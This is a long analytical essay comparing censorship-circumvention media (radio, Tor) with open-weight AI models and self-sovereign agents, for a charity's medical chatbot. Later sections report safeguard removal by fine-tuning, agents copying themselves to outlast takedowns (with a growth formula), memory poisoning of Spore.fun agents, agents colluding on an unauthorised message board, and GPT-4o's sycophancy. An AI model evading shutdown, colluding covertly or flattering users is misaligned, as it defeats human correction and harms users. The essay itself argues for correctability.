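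Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never used it, and hardly any of the rest spent time on the foreign news sites that China blocks. To encourage other students to visit these sites, Chen and Yang sent them quizzes with small cash rewards for four months. Students could find the answers in the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. They kept reading the newspaper and other blocked sites after the rewards stopped, so many seem to have been uninterested at first because they didn't know what the sites offered.

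The reading changed their views. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, newly exposed students were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They became more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and were 64 per cent more likely to consider studying abroad. These increases are relative, so if 10 students in 100 had been considering studying abroad before, a 64 per cent rise would bring the number to about 16.

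Students passed a little of what they learned on to others. Chen and Yang put the low demand and limited sharing into a simple model, and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the uncensored internet. The tool in this experiment was free and easy to get, but without the quizzes hardly any students used it to read blocked news, whereas Roberts's account of censorship as friction suggests that an easier tool would bring in many more readers.

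Beijing students are not typical of the country, and some of the results measure their intentions rather than their actions. The experiment also measured interest in news, and a patient who fears she has an infection may need less encouragement to seek information than a student with no particular interest in politics. She still has to learn that the chatbot exists and have some reason to trust it. The charity should probably spend part of its budget on both, and a nurse's recommendation might encourage patients as the quizzes encouraged students.

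### BBC radio in wartime Italy

During the Second World War, the BBC broadcast to Italians living under fascist rule and then German occupation. If areas with more listeners resisted more, that could be because people who already hated the regime were more likely to tune in. To isolate the effect of the broadcasts, *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) compares months of good and bad reception. The BBC's signal reached Italy by bouncing off a charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and sunspot activity, which is unrelated to Italian politics, affects how well that works.

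A study of BBC radio in Italy found that the broadcasts had a strong effect on political violence, which it used as a measure of the intensity of the resistance. The broadcasts helped resistance groups coordinate but had no lasting role in motivating people to oppose the regime. They seem to have been most useful to Italians who already opposed it.

The method is good at detecting effects that come and go with the signal, but it could miss a slow change of opinion that built up over years of listening. It also leaves open how much of the violence counts as a benefit. German and fascist forces often answered partisan attacks by killing civilians, so better coordination may have led to the deaths of more villagers as well as weakening the occupation. Someone who thinks the resistance was right despite these deaths may still want to know how many there were.

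A downloaded model is also bad at coordinating people, because coordination requires many people to receive the same current information at about the same time, and the copy on the nurse's laptop has no news. A chatbot on foreign servers could supply current information, and an AI agent could also send messages or arrange meetings. Those designs are closer to what the BBC did in Italy, and could likewise help a resistance movement and expose bystanders to reprisals.

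### West German television and a more bearable dictatorship

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used East Germany to test whether foreign broadcasting weakens a dictatorship, as its supporters usually assume. Most East Germans could watch West German television at home, but people around Dresden mostly could not, because they lived in a river valley and too far from the Western transmitters. Using surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret, the researchers estimated the effect of watching from this difference in reception, rather than simply comparing people who chose to watch with people who chose not to.

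Watching seems to have made people more content with life under the dictatorship, and it raised their support for the government. Kern and Hainmueller argue that people watched the Western channels mainly for entertainment, and that a few hours' escape every evening made the rest of life easier to put up with. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country were consistent with this.

Fear of answering honestly in a dictatorship could not alone explain this result unless viewers hid their opinions more than non-viewers did. A more serious concern is that the Dresden area may have differed from the rest of the country in ways the researchers could not fully account for. The result also describes attitudes while the regime was still stable, so it does not show whether television helped protests spread once they had begun in 1989.

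*Information from Abroad*, a more recent survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, similarly found that people who favoured the West and thought less of their own government were more inclined to choose articles that praised foreign countries or criticised China. Yet reading relatively positive articles about foreign countries could improve their opinion of China. Chen and Yang's students became more pessimistic after months of access to uncensored news, so the effect probably depends on what people read and for how long.

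Watching made the East German viewers happier, so the result would disappoint only someone who wanted the broadcasts to bring down the government. A good medical chatbot could have the same effect, because patients who get reliable answers have one less reason to be angry about the state's hospitals. The charity can accept this if its purpose is to treat patients, but a donor paying for political change might not.

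### Serbian radio across the Croatian border

The clearest evidence of harm from cross-border media concerns people the broadcasters were not trying to reach. *Cross-border media and nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2011) studied villages in eastern Croatia, where Serbs and Croats had fought a war in the 1990s. Serbian public radio made its programmes for Serbs in Serbia, but its signal reached some of these villages. Many Croats there listened, mostly for the non-political programmes, but also heard nationalist content.

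Villages that could receive Serbian radio gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2012), a later version of the paper, reports that some voters had switched from a moderate nationalist party to extreme ones. The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment and found that hearing Serbian radio increased anti-Serbian feeling among Croats. Villages that receive a signal may differ from their neighbours in other ways, but in the laboratory the researchers controlled who heard the radio.

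The region had recently been at war, so the same programmes might have annoyed listeners elsewhere without changing their votes. The laboratory results show an immediate reaction, which may fade, but the graffiti and votes suggest the hostility lasted long enough to affect village life.

Croatia's Serbs suffered most, and they faced the hostility whether or not they listened. A survey of listeners would have missed them, and might even have found that listeners were satisfied, since they had chosen to tune in. Any assessment of the charity's chatbot should therefore include people who never use it. The main risk may come from answers on subjects other than HIV. If users also asked the chatbot about an ethnic conflict, a slanted answer could make them more hostile to a neighboring minority, and the charity might never hear about it.

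### What researchers found on Tor's hidden sites

Researchers could measure radio's effects on a population, but those studying Tor have mostly had to infer harm from the onion services (hidden sites) that people run, search for or visit.

Moore and Rid (2016), in *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, used a program to collect the text of onion sites and sort them into categories. They found 5,205 live sites, of which 2,723 had enough content to classify. They classified 1,547 as illicit, which is 57 per cent of the classified sites and 30 per cent of all the live sites. Drugs were the largest category. Motherboard's *study claims dark web sites are most commonly used for crime* quotes their conclusion that the most common uses of onion sites are criminal.

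Ungothep (2016), a critic on a Tor mailing list, complained that the researchers had taken their addresses from public indexes and had used ten illicit categories but only one for everything else. Sites that nobody lists could not have entered the sample, but their absence matters less because they receive little traffic. Owenson, Cortes and Lewman, in *The darknet's smaller than we thought*, compared the sites a crawler could find by following public links with a fuller list from relays they ran themselves. The crawler found under half the sites, but those sites received 98 per cent of the requests. The most popular sites it missed included control points for networks of hijacked computers and several child abuse sites.

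The most detailed work on child abuse material comes from Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*. They collected text from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023, and concluded that about a fifth of sites shared such material. In the random samples of 1,000 sites that they read, the share was 9 per cent in 2018, 27.2 per cent in 2021 and 22.1 per cent in January 2023. For legal and ethical reasons they read only text, so they relied on each site's description of what it offered.

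They also analysed five years of records from Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites that Nurmi created. Abuse-related phrases appeared in 6.7 per cent of about 239 million queries, but in 11.1 per cent of about 110 million search sessions. The share of sessions can be higher because a session contained about 2.2 queries on average, and a single abuse-related query was enough to classify the whole session as harmful.

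Neither figure is a share of Tor users, because most people on Tor never open Ahmia and one person can start many sessions. Ahmia also removes abuse sites from its results and sends people who search for them to self-help pages, so some offenders probably use other search engines. When the researchers tested the 26 most visited, 21 returned abuse material.

Those self-help pages reached some people. Nurmi and colleagues invited searchers to fill in an anonymous survey and analysed 11,470 responses. Of those who answered the question, 48.1 per cent wanted to stop viewing the material, but only 14 per cent had sought help. People who agree to such a survey are probably more troubled by their behaviour than those who ignore it. Still, the project shows that people can reduce harm on a network they cannot shut down. In November 2023 Nurmi blocked all sexual searches on Ahmia, accepting that this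 would also stop legal ones.

### Who uses hidden sites in free and unfree countries

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*, tried to estimate harmful use among all Tor users. They collected data from some of the relays through which users enter Tor, where they could see a user's country but not which sites the user visited. They could still estimate how many users were going to onion services. They treated onion service use as a sign of probable harm and visits to the ordinary web as probably beneficial.

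In an average country on an average day, about 6.7 per cent of Tor users connected to onion services. The estimate was 7.8 per cent in countries Freedom House rated free, 6.7 per cent in those rated partly free and 4.8 per cent in those rated not free. Lindner's *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* concludes that mostly rich, free countries bear more of Tor's potential harms, while people under repressive governments get a disproportionate share of its benefits.

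The weak point is the assumption about which visits are harmful. Activists use onion services to reach Facebook or to blog anonymously. Lindner accepts that not all onion sites are harmful, but says most visits to them go to content that is bad for society. Visits to the ordinary web are not all harmless either. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, wrote in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94 per cent of the requests reaching its customers through Tor were malicious, by which it meant automated requests such as attacks. A few programs can send many requests, so that figure is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

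An average across countries also gives a small country as much weight as a large one. Lindner reports that New Zealand and Liechtenstein have unusually high rates but few users, which pulls the average up. In countries that block Tor's public relays, many people connect through unlisted ones, so the researchers' relays probably missed them.

The gap between free and unfree countries may be real despite these objections. If people in repressive countries have more legitimate reasons to use onion services, the real difference in harmful use is larger than three percentage points. But the study covers where users are, not where victims are, and a man in a free country who downloads abuse images may be harming a child in a poor or repressive one. The data therefore don't establish Lindner's claim that free countries bear the harms.

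### How one network can be 1 per cent or 80 per cent harmful

The highest estimate for onion services comes from a study of visits. For *The Tor Dark Net*, Owen and Savage (2015) ran 40 relays for six months and recorded how often people looked up each onion service, a step Tor takes before connecting to a site. They estimated that about 45,000 services were active at any one time and found that people requested child abuse sites most often. When Owen first presented the results, Smithsonian Magazine's *Pedophiles Seem to Make Up a Huge Chunk of Anonymized Web Traffic* reported that more than four in five visits to onion sites went to such material.

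The Tor Project replied that onion services made up only 1.5 per cent of Tor's traffic. It also pointed out that Owen examined content at the end of the six months, when most of the sites he had recorded were gone, so abuse sites might have dominated the results because they lasted longer. Nick Mathewson added in the Tor Project's *Some thoughts on Hidden Services* that look-ups are a poor guide to how many people visit sites. Someone who spends hours on one site causes about one look-up, while someone who glances at 100 sites causes about 100. Unreliable sites cause repeated look-ups, and many look-ups probably come from automated scanners, perhaps including some run by organisations that fight abuse.

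An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10,000 people use an anonymity network on one day. Of these, 9,300 visit only ordinary websites and 700 use onion services. Of the onion service users, 100 are looking for abuse material and look up 48 sites each. The other 600 look up two each. There are 500 onion sites, 100 of which share abuse material.

| What the researcher counts | Harmful | Total | Share |
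|---|---|---|---|
| People seeking abuse material, among all users | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| People using any onion service, among all users | 700 | 10,000 | 7% |
| People seeking abuse material, among onion users | 100 | 700 | 14% |
| Onion sites that share abuse material | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Look-ups by people seeking abuse material | 4,800 | 6,000 | 80% |

The figures of 7, 20 and 80 per cent are close to the results of Jardine and colleagues, Nurmi and colleagues, and Owen, respectively. All three results could therefore be correct for the same network, even if only one user in a hundred were looking for abuse material.

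The 1 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, because the published figures are also consistent with a higher share. Suppose instead that 300 people looked up 16 abuse sites each, and the other 400 onion users looked up three sites each. The 7, 20 and 80 per cent would stay the same, but the people seeking abuse material would be 3 per cent of all users.

The right measure depends on the decision. A government considering blocking Tor altogether should look at all users, because all of them would lose access. Tor's developers would need to know about the people who use onion services if they were deciding whether to drop them. Police deciding which sites to investigate may care most about visits. Percentages don't measure how serious the harm is, and the harm done by 100 people who pay for the abuse of children could outweigh the benefit to 9,300 people reading the news.

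### Hiding the reader and hiding the site

Some critics of Tor object only to onion services. An article in Lawfare, for example, calls the Tor Browser, which hides visitors to ordinary sites, an important service for individuals. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *tor backgrounder* describes onion services as among the most common online resources for making abuse material available, and argues that the organisation behind Tor has "the power and resources to dramatically reduce" the problem.

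A Tor developer wrote in the comments under the Tor Project's reply that the project periodically considers dropping onion services. He wanted to keep them because they were at an early stage and had promising uses, such as chat systems with no central point where anyone could track users. Mathewson's broader defence is that a privacy tool nobody abuses would have to be so weak or so hard to use that nobody would want it.

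That is true of privacy tools in general, but it doesn't show that every feature does more good than harm. The evidence suggests that much of Tor's benefit to censored people comes from reaching ordinary websites, while its worst documented harms involve onion services, which are sites whose location Tor hides. The charity's patients need to hide from the target state, but they can do that by using Tor to reach an ordinary website. The charity itself has less need to hide, because its servers are in a friendly country and its director has given her name. It would need an onion service only if its own government turned against it or if the extra protection for patients proved important.

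### What is known about open-weight models

Evidence of AI misuse is growing, but it consists mostly of counts with no total to compare them with. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes how the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

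This is good evidence that open models help criminals. It does not show how much of the rise came from open models rather than resold access, or how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. The resold access matters for the critics' case because some attackers were already getting help from models that a company could switch off. Keeping every model on a company's servers would have made their work harder without stopping it.

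Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted one kind of misuse more precisely in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to imitate identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times. These figures have the same limits as counts of onion sites and look-ups. They don't measure how many women have been harmed, because one person may download a file and never use it, while another makes thousands of images with it.

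The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. It said that offenders appeared to have adapted freely available models. The count depends partly on where analysts look, but that could hardly explain so large an increase.

The closest estimate of the share of use that is harmful comes from a survey by two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, of open models running on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those instructions could enable harmful activity. That is close to the 6.7 per cent that Jardine and colleagues found for Tor, but the survey figure measures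 how operators set up their models rather than how anyone used them. The survey also could not cover models on private laptops, where both the nurse and a careful criminal would keep one.

### The missing measure of benefit

No comparable figure seems to exist for dissidents. The Human Rights Foundation has described its grants, training camps and some of its projects, but these descriptions do not show how many activists rely on open models or whether the models made anyone safer. Freedom House's scores measure how badly people need a way around censorship, but not how many use AI to get around it. Counting the customers of China's relay services would be a poor substitute, because many are developers who want help with code.

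An experiment like Chen and Yang's would be the best way to fill the gap in evidence. Researchers could give an uncensored model to a random group of volunteers, encourage some of them to use it, and compare what they knew and did a year later. But the risk to the volunteers would be hard to justify in a country that punishes people for using such a model. A study of exiles would be safer but less informative, because exiles can already read what they like.

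Harm is also easier to notice than benefit. A fraud victim may go to the police, and analysts can find an abuse video. A patient who took the right dose because of a chatbot has nothing to report, and a dissident who escaped arrest has good reason to keep quiet about how. Some harm goes unnoticed too, such as a wrong answer that a patient never traces to the chatbot. But people who judge open models only by known cases will probably underestimate the benefits, as they would with Tor if they knew it only from court records. Supporters still cannot assume that the unreported benefits are large, since free access alone led few of Chen and Yang's students to read blocked news.

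This problem is especially acute for the charity, because keeping no record of conversations is safest for its users. It could keep a daily count of questions on each topic and delete the questions, as long as the counts were too coarse to identify anyone. The counts would show donors that people ask the chatbot about medicine, but not how many of them took the right dose. The charity could also ask clinics across the border whether their patients were better informed than before.

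## How an AI system differs from a radio station or a network

Radio stations and Tor pass on what people have said or written, whereas an AI system composes its own answers, supplies skills its users lack and can act on their behalf. The precedents are therefore a better guide to whether governments can stop such a system than to how much good or harm it will do.

When Radio Free Europe told Hungarians how to fight tanks, it used a script that the station's adviser could read afterwards. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and nobody at the charity approves it first. Because it fits the answer to the person asking, it can also flatter each user separately, which a radio station can't do with its listeners. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o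 flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI, which ran the model on its own servers, went back to the previous version.

A model also does work that a listener or reader would have to do alone. A radio programme about sepsis can teach a nurse to recognise it, while a good model can help her adjust a dose for a small child with weak kidneys. The same ability lets a fraudster who writes poor English produce a convincing fake letter from a bank. Tor would hide his identity but wouldn't help him write the letter. Studies of radio and VPNs may therefore understate how much a chatbot could help both patients and criminals.

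The precedents help least with AI systems that take actions themselves. Hungarians who heard the broadcasts still had to decide whether to fight. An AI agent can send a payment or a message without anyone deciding anything further, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone can reject them.

### Four kinds of system

The charity could build its chatbot in several ways, and which one it chooses matters more than the fact that it uses AI.

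| System | Benefit to a censored user | Worst plausible harm | Who could correct it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small offline reference model | Answers during a blackout, with no outside record of the questions | The same wrong dose in every copy | Each user, by deleting or replacing the copy | A smuggled medical book |
| Relay to a hosted model | The most capable models, even where their makers don't offer them | The relay gives users' questions to the police | The relay's operator or the model's developer | A VPN |
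| Hosted model that no provider can inspect | A capable model, and questions that the host cannot read | Help with a serious crime that nobody notices | The charity, by replacing the program, or the host, by switching off the machine | A website reached through Tor |
| Self-sovereign agent | A service that continues if the charity closes or gives in to threats | Theft or attacks that continue after people discover them | Perhaps nobody, though hosts may stop single copies | Radio Caroline with no crew |

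An offline model is much like a book, except that a doctor can check every page of a book before smugglers carry it over the border but can't check every answer a model might give. The charity can test the questions users are most likely to ask and tell them which subjects it has not tested.

Of the four, a relay gives users the best answers but the least security. Its operator can read what they ask, just as a VPN company can see which sites its customers visit. The model's developer can also end the service by closing the relay's account, so a relay is easier to correct than the other three but also easier to lose.

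The third system runs in a trusted execution environment on a rented machine. Hu and Rong explain that the processor can issue a cryptographic proof that the program inside matches a published version, so a patient's software can check the proof before sending a question. The charity can include a filter for dangerous requests, and users cannot remove it because they don't control the machine. But if someone gets around the filter, the charity will not see it. The risk depends on what the model can do. A model that knows mainly medicine and law could probably run this way safely, but one that is also expert at hacking would need much closer supervision.

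### What survives when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, removes most of the developer's control. Casper and colleagues note that a user with the weights can trivially disable any filter that runs outside the model. The developer can no longer see what people ask, close the accounts of those who misuse the model, or take back a bad version. OpenAI could withdraw its update to GPT-4o, but it has no reliable way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

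Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much once people can retrain it. People have already retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers who try to make models resist such retraining often report success against thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps.

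A more durable method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This has worked fairly well for whole fields of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. One team's filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. A charity that chose a filtered model would need to check that the model still knew enough about infections.

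Filtering also does not stop users from giving the model the information it lacks. In one test, a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. A model trained in the field might still use such texts much more effectively than one without that training, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this with large models.

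Developers report little work on any of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone retrains the model to be harmful, and none of the ten mentioned training a model to resist such retraining or releasing it in stages. The developers may have done more than they reported.

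These weaknesses matter much less for the charity than for a laboratory that publishes a leading model, because a small medical model contains little that would help a serious criminal, who can download something better. The charity should worry more about people tampering with its own model. The target state could circulate an altered copy that gave bad advice about contraception, and a nurse who got it from a colleague might not notice. The charity could publish a digital fingerprint of the genuine file so that she could check her copy. The fingerprint would not match copies that people had compressed to fit cheaper laptops, and compression can erase the hidden marks that some developers put in their models to identify them.

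### Agents that pay their own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Qu and colleagues, defines a self-sovereign agent by four properties. The agent works without human supervision, obtains and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between machines so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change. Under this definition, it can still have a goal that its developer chose, such as earning money or staying in operation.

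An agent can have some of these properties without the others. If it pays its own bills but runs on one company's servers, that company can stop it no matter how much money the agent has. The agent becomes hard to stop only when it can also replace the copies it loses.

Qu and colleagues' two conditions, that expected revenue covers running costs and that new copies appear faster than other people take old ones down, are connected because new copies cost money. If an agent spends its whole surplus on copies, their number grows only when

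(E[R] − C) / K > d,

where E[R] and C are again expected revenue and running cost over some period, now for a single copy, K is the cost of starting another copy, and d is the share of copies that others shut down in that period.

Suppose each copy earns $40 a day and costs $35 to run, which leaves $150 a month. If a new copy costs $600, 100 copies can pay for 25 more each month. If hosts shut down 20 of every 100 each month, the population grows by 5 per cent a month, and 100 copies become about 180 in a year. Now suppose online markets charge each copy another $2 a day. Every copy still makes a profit, but 100 copies can pay for only 15 new ones a month. The population falls by 5 per cent a month, to about 54 after a year.

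Governments could therefore shrink a population of agents without making any single agent unprofitable, because in this model an agent that only breaks even cannot replace anything it loses. A small charge would have much less effect on agents that earn far more than they spend, and how many such agents exist depends on how good AI becomes at paid work.

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that agents struggled to do such work, citing *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. The 2.5 per cent figure is therefore out of date as evidence that agents cannot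 do paid work.

Even a high score on the index would not show that an agent could support itself, because the score leaves out the cost of running the agent, the search for customers and competition from other agents. An agent built on a hosted model would stop working if the model's developer closed the agent's account, so an agent that nobody could cut off would need an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by 6 to 12 months, so an agent using one would probably be somewhat worse at paid work than an agent using the newest hosted model.

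### Why people build them

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on ten public talks and interviews with 13 people who have experience of agents that hold their own money and run on decentralised systems. The main motive it reports is distrust of human operators. Investors in a fund worry that its manager will steal their money, and an agent whose keys nobody else holds seems to remove that danger. One developer said, "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do".

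Resistance to censorship was another motive, but the uses people described were mostly managing funds, voting in online organisations and playing characters in games. Five of the 13 interviewees worked for or had founded companies that provide computing for such agents, so they had a commercial reason to praise the agents. The researchers found many of the others through earlier interviewees and left ordinary users for later studies. The study is good evidence of what some builders want, but it does not show that censored people want the same thing.

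An investor wants to be sure that nobody can change the program and take the money, but a patient wants somebody to change it when the advice is wrong. Hu and colleagues point out that sealing a model away from dishonest people does nothing about the model's own mistakes and prevents honest people from fixing them.

The interviews also suggest that few of these agents were beyond control. One developer said that most would collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to outside services. Another accepted legal responsibility for an agent because their team controlled whether it kept running.

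### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to let agents support and copy themselves. The team behind Phala Network, a platform that rents out sealed computing, launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild*.

Each agent issued a novelty cryptocurrency and promoted it on the social media platform X. If the coins reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could launch offspring with slightly altered settings. If they did not reach it in time, for example within 14 days, the program was designed to end the agent. The first agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 had stopped, while the original was still running with about $114,000 in its wallet.

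The agents also needed far more human help than the project's rules implied. Traders used automated programs to buy up a new agent's coins as soon as they went on sale, which drove away other buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to prevent this. The agents also depended on X, which can suspend accounts and limits how often they can post.

A study by Hu and Rong reports that Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch that let them end any agent at will. A developer quoted in *Trustless Autonomy* also described adding one, which stopped an agent whose coins had lost value for two weeks. Hu and Rong contradicted their study when they later wrote in *Sovereign Agents* that even the people who launch Spore.fun's agents cannot terminate them. Unless the developers have since removed the kill switch, Spore.fun is not an example of a system nobody can stop.

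The experiment also shows a danger that a radio station does not face. The agents stored messages from users and drew on them in later posts, so hostile users could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it repeatedly. Within about two weeks, two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, took opposite positions on whether people should help design their offspring. If the charity's chatbot learned from its users in this way, opponents could teach it false medical advice, and two clinics that started with the same program could receive different answers. The charity can avoid this by not letting the model learn from conversations, but it would then have to correct outdated advice itself.

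### A rogue system is not always an unstoppable one

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000. Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls these agents rogue but not sovereign, because OpenAI could still have switched them off.

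The reverse is also possible. A self-sovereign medical chatbot could do exactly what the charity intended for years and still be impossible to stop if its advice became dangerous. Good behaviour so far is therefore no substitute for an off switch, which only helps if somebody notices the problem in time to use it.

### Does a good purpose ever need the fourth kind?

The best reason to build a self-sovereign chatbot is that the target state would have nobody at the charity to threaten. Trustees abroad could hold the off switch instead, but a persecuted minority may have no friendly country where it could find them. An offline model would still help these people, but it could not tell them which hospital was open that day. A self-sovereign chatbot might therefore be necessary when people need current information, no state will protect the service and nobody can safely run it. The Human Rights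 Foundation's grants and the interviews in *Trustless Autonomy* include no such case.

Even then, a design like Tor's might be better. Volunteers in many countries run Tor's relays, and each can switch off their own machine, but no single volunteer or government can shut down the network. The charity could likewise help volunteers run separate copies of the chatbot. If one copy gave a wrong dose, its operator could stop it that day, and the other operators could decide whether to install a correction. The target state might find and threaten some volunteers, but it would have to reach all of them to end the service.

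A self-sovereign chatbot would also have to earn money. Radio Caroline sold airtime to American evangelists when it needed income, although its listeners had tuned in for music. A medical chatbot in the same position might promote the products of whoever paid it, and patients would have no director to complain to. Donors could support it instead, but then it would depend on people again.

Donations could also keep the charity's chatbot running for too long. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative fiction about a technical standard, describes agents that outlive their owners. Such an agent stops when its money runs out, but anyone can restart it decades later by paying its bills. This is a real problem for medicine, because if a stranger restarted the chatbot in 2045, it might still recommend the antibiotics of 2026.

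If a charity did face an emergency that only an unstoppable agent could meet, it could at least give the agent a deadline like Spore.fun's. If the program ended itself after a month, a censor would have nobody to threaten during that month, and the deadline would limit how long a mistake could last. This would work only if the agent could not rewrite its own program or start copies without the same deadline, so the agent would have to give up two of the four properties that make an agent self-sovereign.

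## Who decides that a purpose is good, and who is liable

Somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's purpose deserves protection, even if the chatbot has an off switch. In August 2026 the United States made such a judgement about Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that had run free email, blogs and websites for activists since 2001. The American government called these services, which the collective described as tools for digital self-defence, infrastructure for terrorists. Eleven days later the collective announced that it would close.

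### The sanctions on Autistici/Inventati

On 26 August the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, listed the collective as a "Specially Designated Global Terrorist". According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*, the collective supplied hosting, encrypted email and chat to violent far-left groups and to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the United States, Britain and the European Union have all designated as a terrorist organisation. The Treasury also said the collective served only people and groups that it had vetted and believed shared its politics.

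The State Department linked the collective's users to sabotage of European railways and bombings of crisis pregnancy centres in the United States. Reddick (2026) points out in *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation* that the department did not accuse the collective itself of organising any attack. The department accused it of knowingly choosing bad customers. A host that selects customers by their politics cannot claim to know little about them as easily as an ordinary hosting company can.

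The collective rejected the charge. Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026) says that a registered association managed the servers, and that Italian courts had cleared the association in every past case over its users' actions. The collective also questions how far providing email or hosting can count as material support for terrorism. This is the collective's own account of its record, but Domani's *Si chiude la storia di Autistici/Inventati* also reports that no Italian or European court had ever made such an accusation, and that Washington published no evidence.

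The collective lost its main suppliers within a week. PayPal suspended its account on 27 August. The next day its main web address stopped working because the registry for .org addresses had put it on hold. On 1 September its Italian bank, Banca Etica, froze its account. PayPal and the registry are American, so the sanctions applied to them directly, although the registry has not said publicly why it acted. The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation* (2026) incorrectly groups them with the bank as non-American firms that responded to American pressure.

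Only the bank was outside the United States' jurisdiction to enforce its sanctions. Italy's interior ministry said it had no obligation to apply them, and the bank condemned the political use of such listings. But the bank froze the account because it feared secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms for dealing with a listed organisation. Domani's *Autistici/Inventati vince il ricorso contro Banca Etica* quotes the bank as saying that losing its American intermediaries would leave all its customers without credit or debit cards.

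The collective switched off its services, including about 16,000 mailboxes and 10,000 blogs, on 18 September. On 20 November, after the services had been off for nine weeks, a court in Pisa ordered the bank to restore the account, and the bank decided not to appeal, according to *AI ODV wins court case vs Banca Etica* (2026), on the supporters' site Keep the Internet free.

The administration that did this was also developing freedom.gov to help Europeans get around their own governments' blocks. VOA's *Countering Far Left Terrorism*, an editorial from the American state broadcaster, condemns the collective's tools for keeping violent groups "beyond the reach of the law". Helping people read banned news is consistent with opposing tools that help people plan bombings, but the collective's tools could do both, and the American government alone decided which use to judge them by.

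### Purpose, use and process

A government, court or donor could judge a system by its declared purpose, by how people actually use it, or by the process that holds it accountable to the people it affects.

A declared purpose is easy to check but also easy to fake. Fraudsters could publish a charter about helping patients, and sincere builders can still release a chatbot that recommends lethal doses. Honesty can also count against a builder, because it gives authorities more to cite. Autistici/Inventati said openly that it was antifascist and anticapitalist and accepted only compatible projects, and the US Treasury cited this policy against it.

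Actual use is better evidence, but only if somebody can observe it, and the studies of Tor reach different results depending on what researchers count. Judging services by their use also favours those that monitor their users over those that keep no record of conversations, such as the charity's chatbot. For a self-sovereign agent, this evidence comes too late, because nobody can observe how the agent is used until after its release.

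A system passes a test of process if the people it affects can complain, get a reasoned decision from someone independent, and appeal. They don't have to agree about contraception or capitalism. Hu and Rong's conditions for protocols, such as contestability and non-domination, are one version of this test.

This test can also fail, because a fair procedure can approve a harmful system. Somebody must also decide who takes part. If the target state may object to every answer, it can overwhelm the charity with complaints, but if only users may object, a minority that the chatbot slanders has no say. And people in hiding often cannot hold public hearings or publish their names.

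Autistici/Inventati did fairly well on process. It had a legal form, made decisions by consensus and answered to Italian courts. That also made it easy to close, because sanctions could target its bank account, its web address and the people known to run it. It refused cryptocurrency, which would have been harder to freeze than a bank account.

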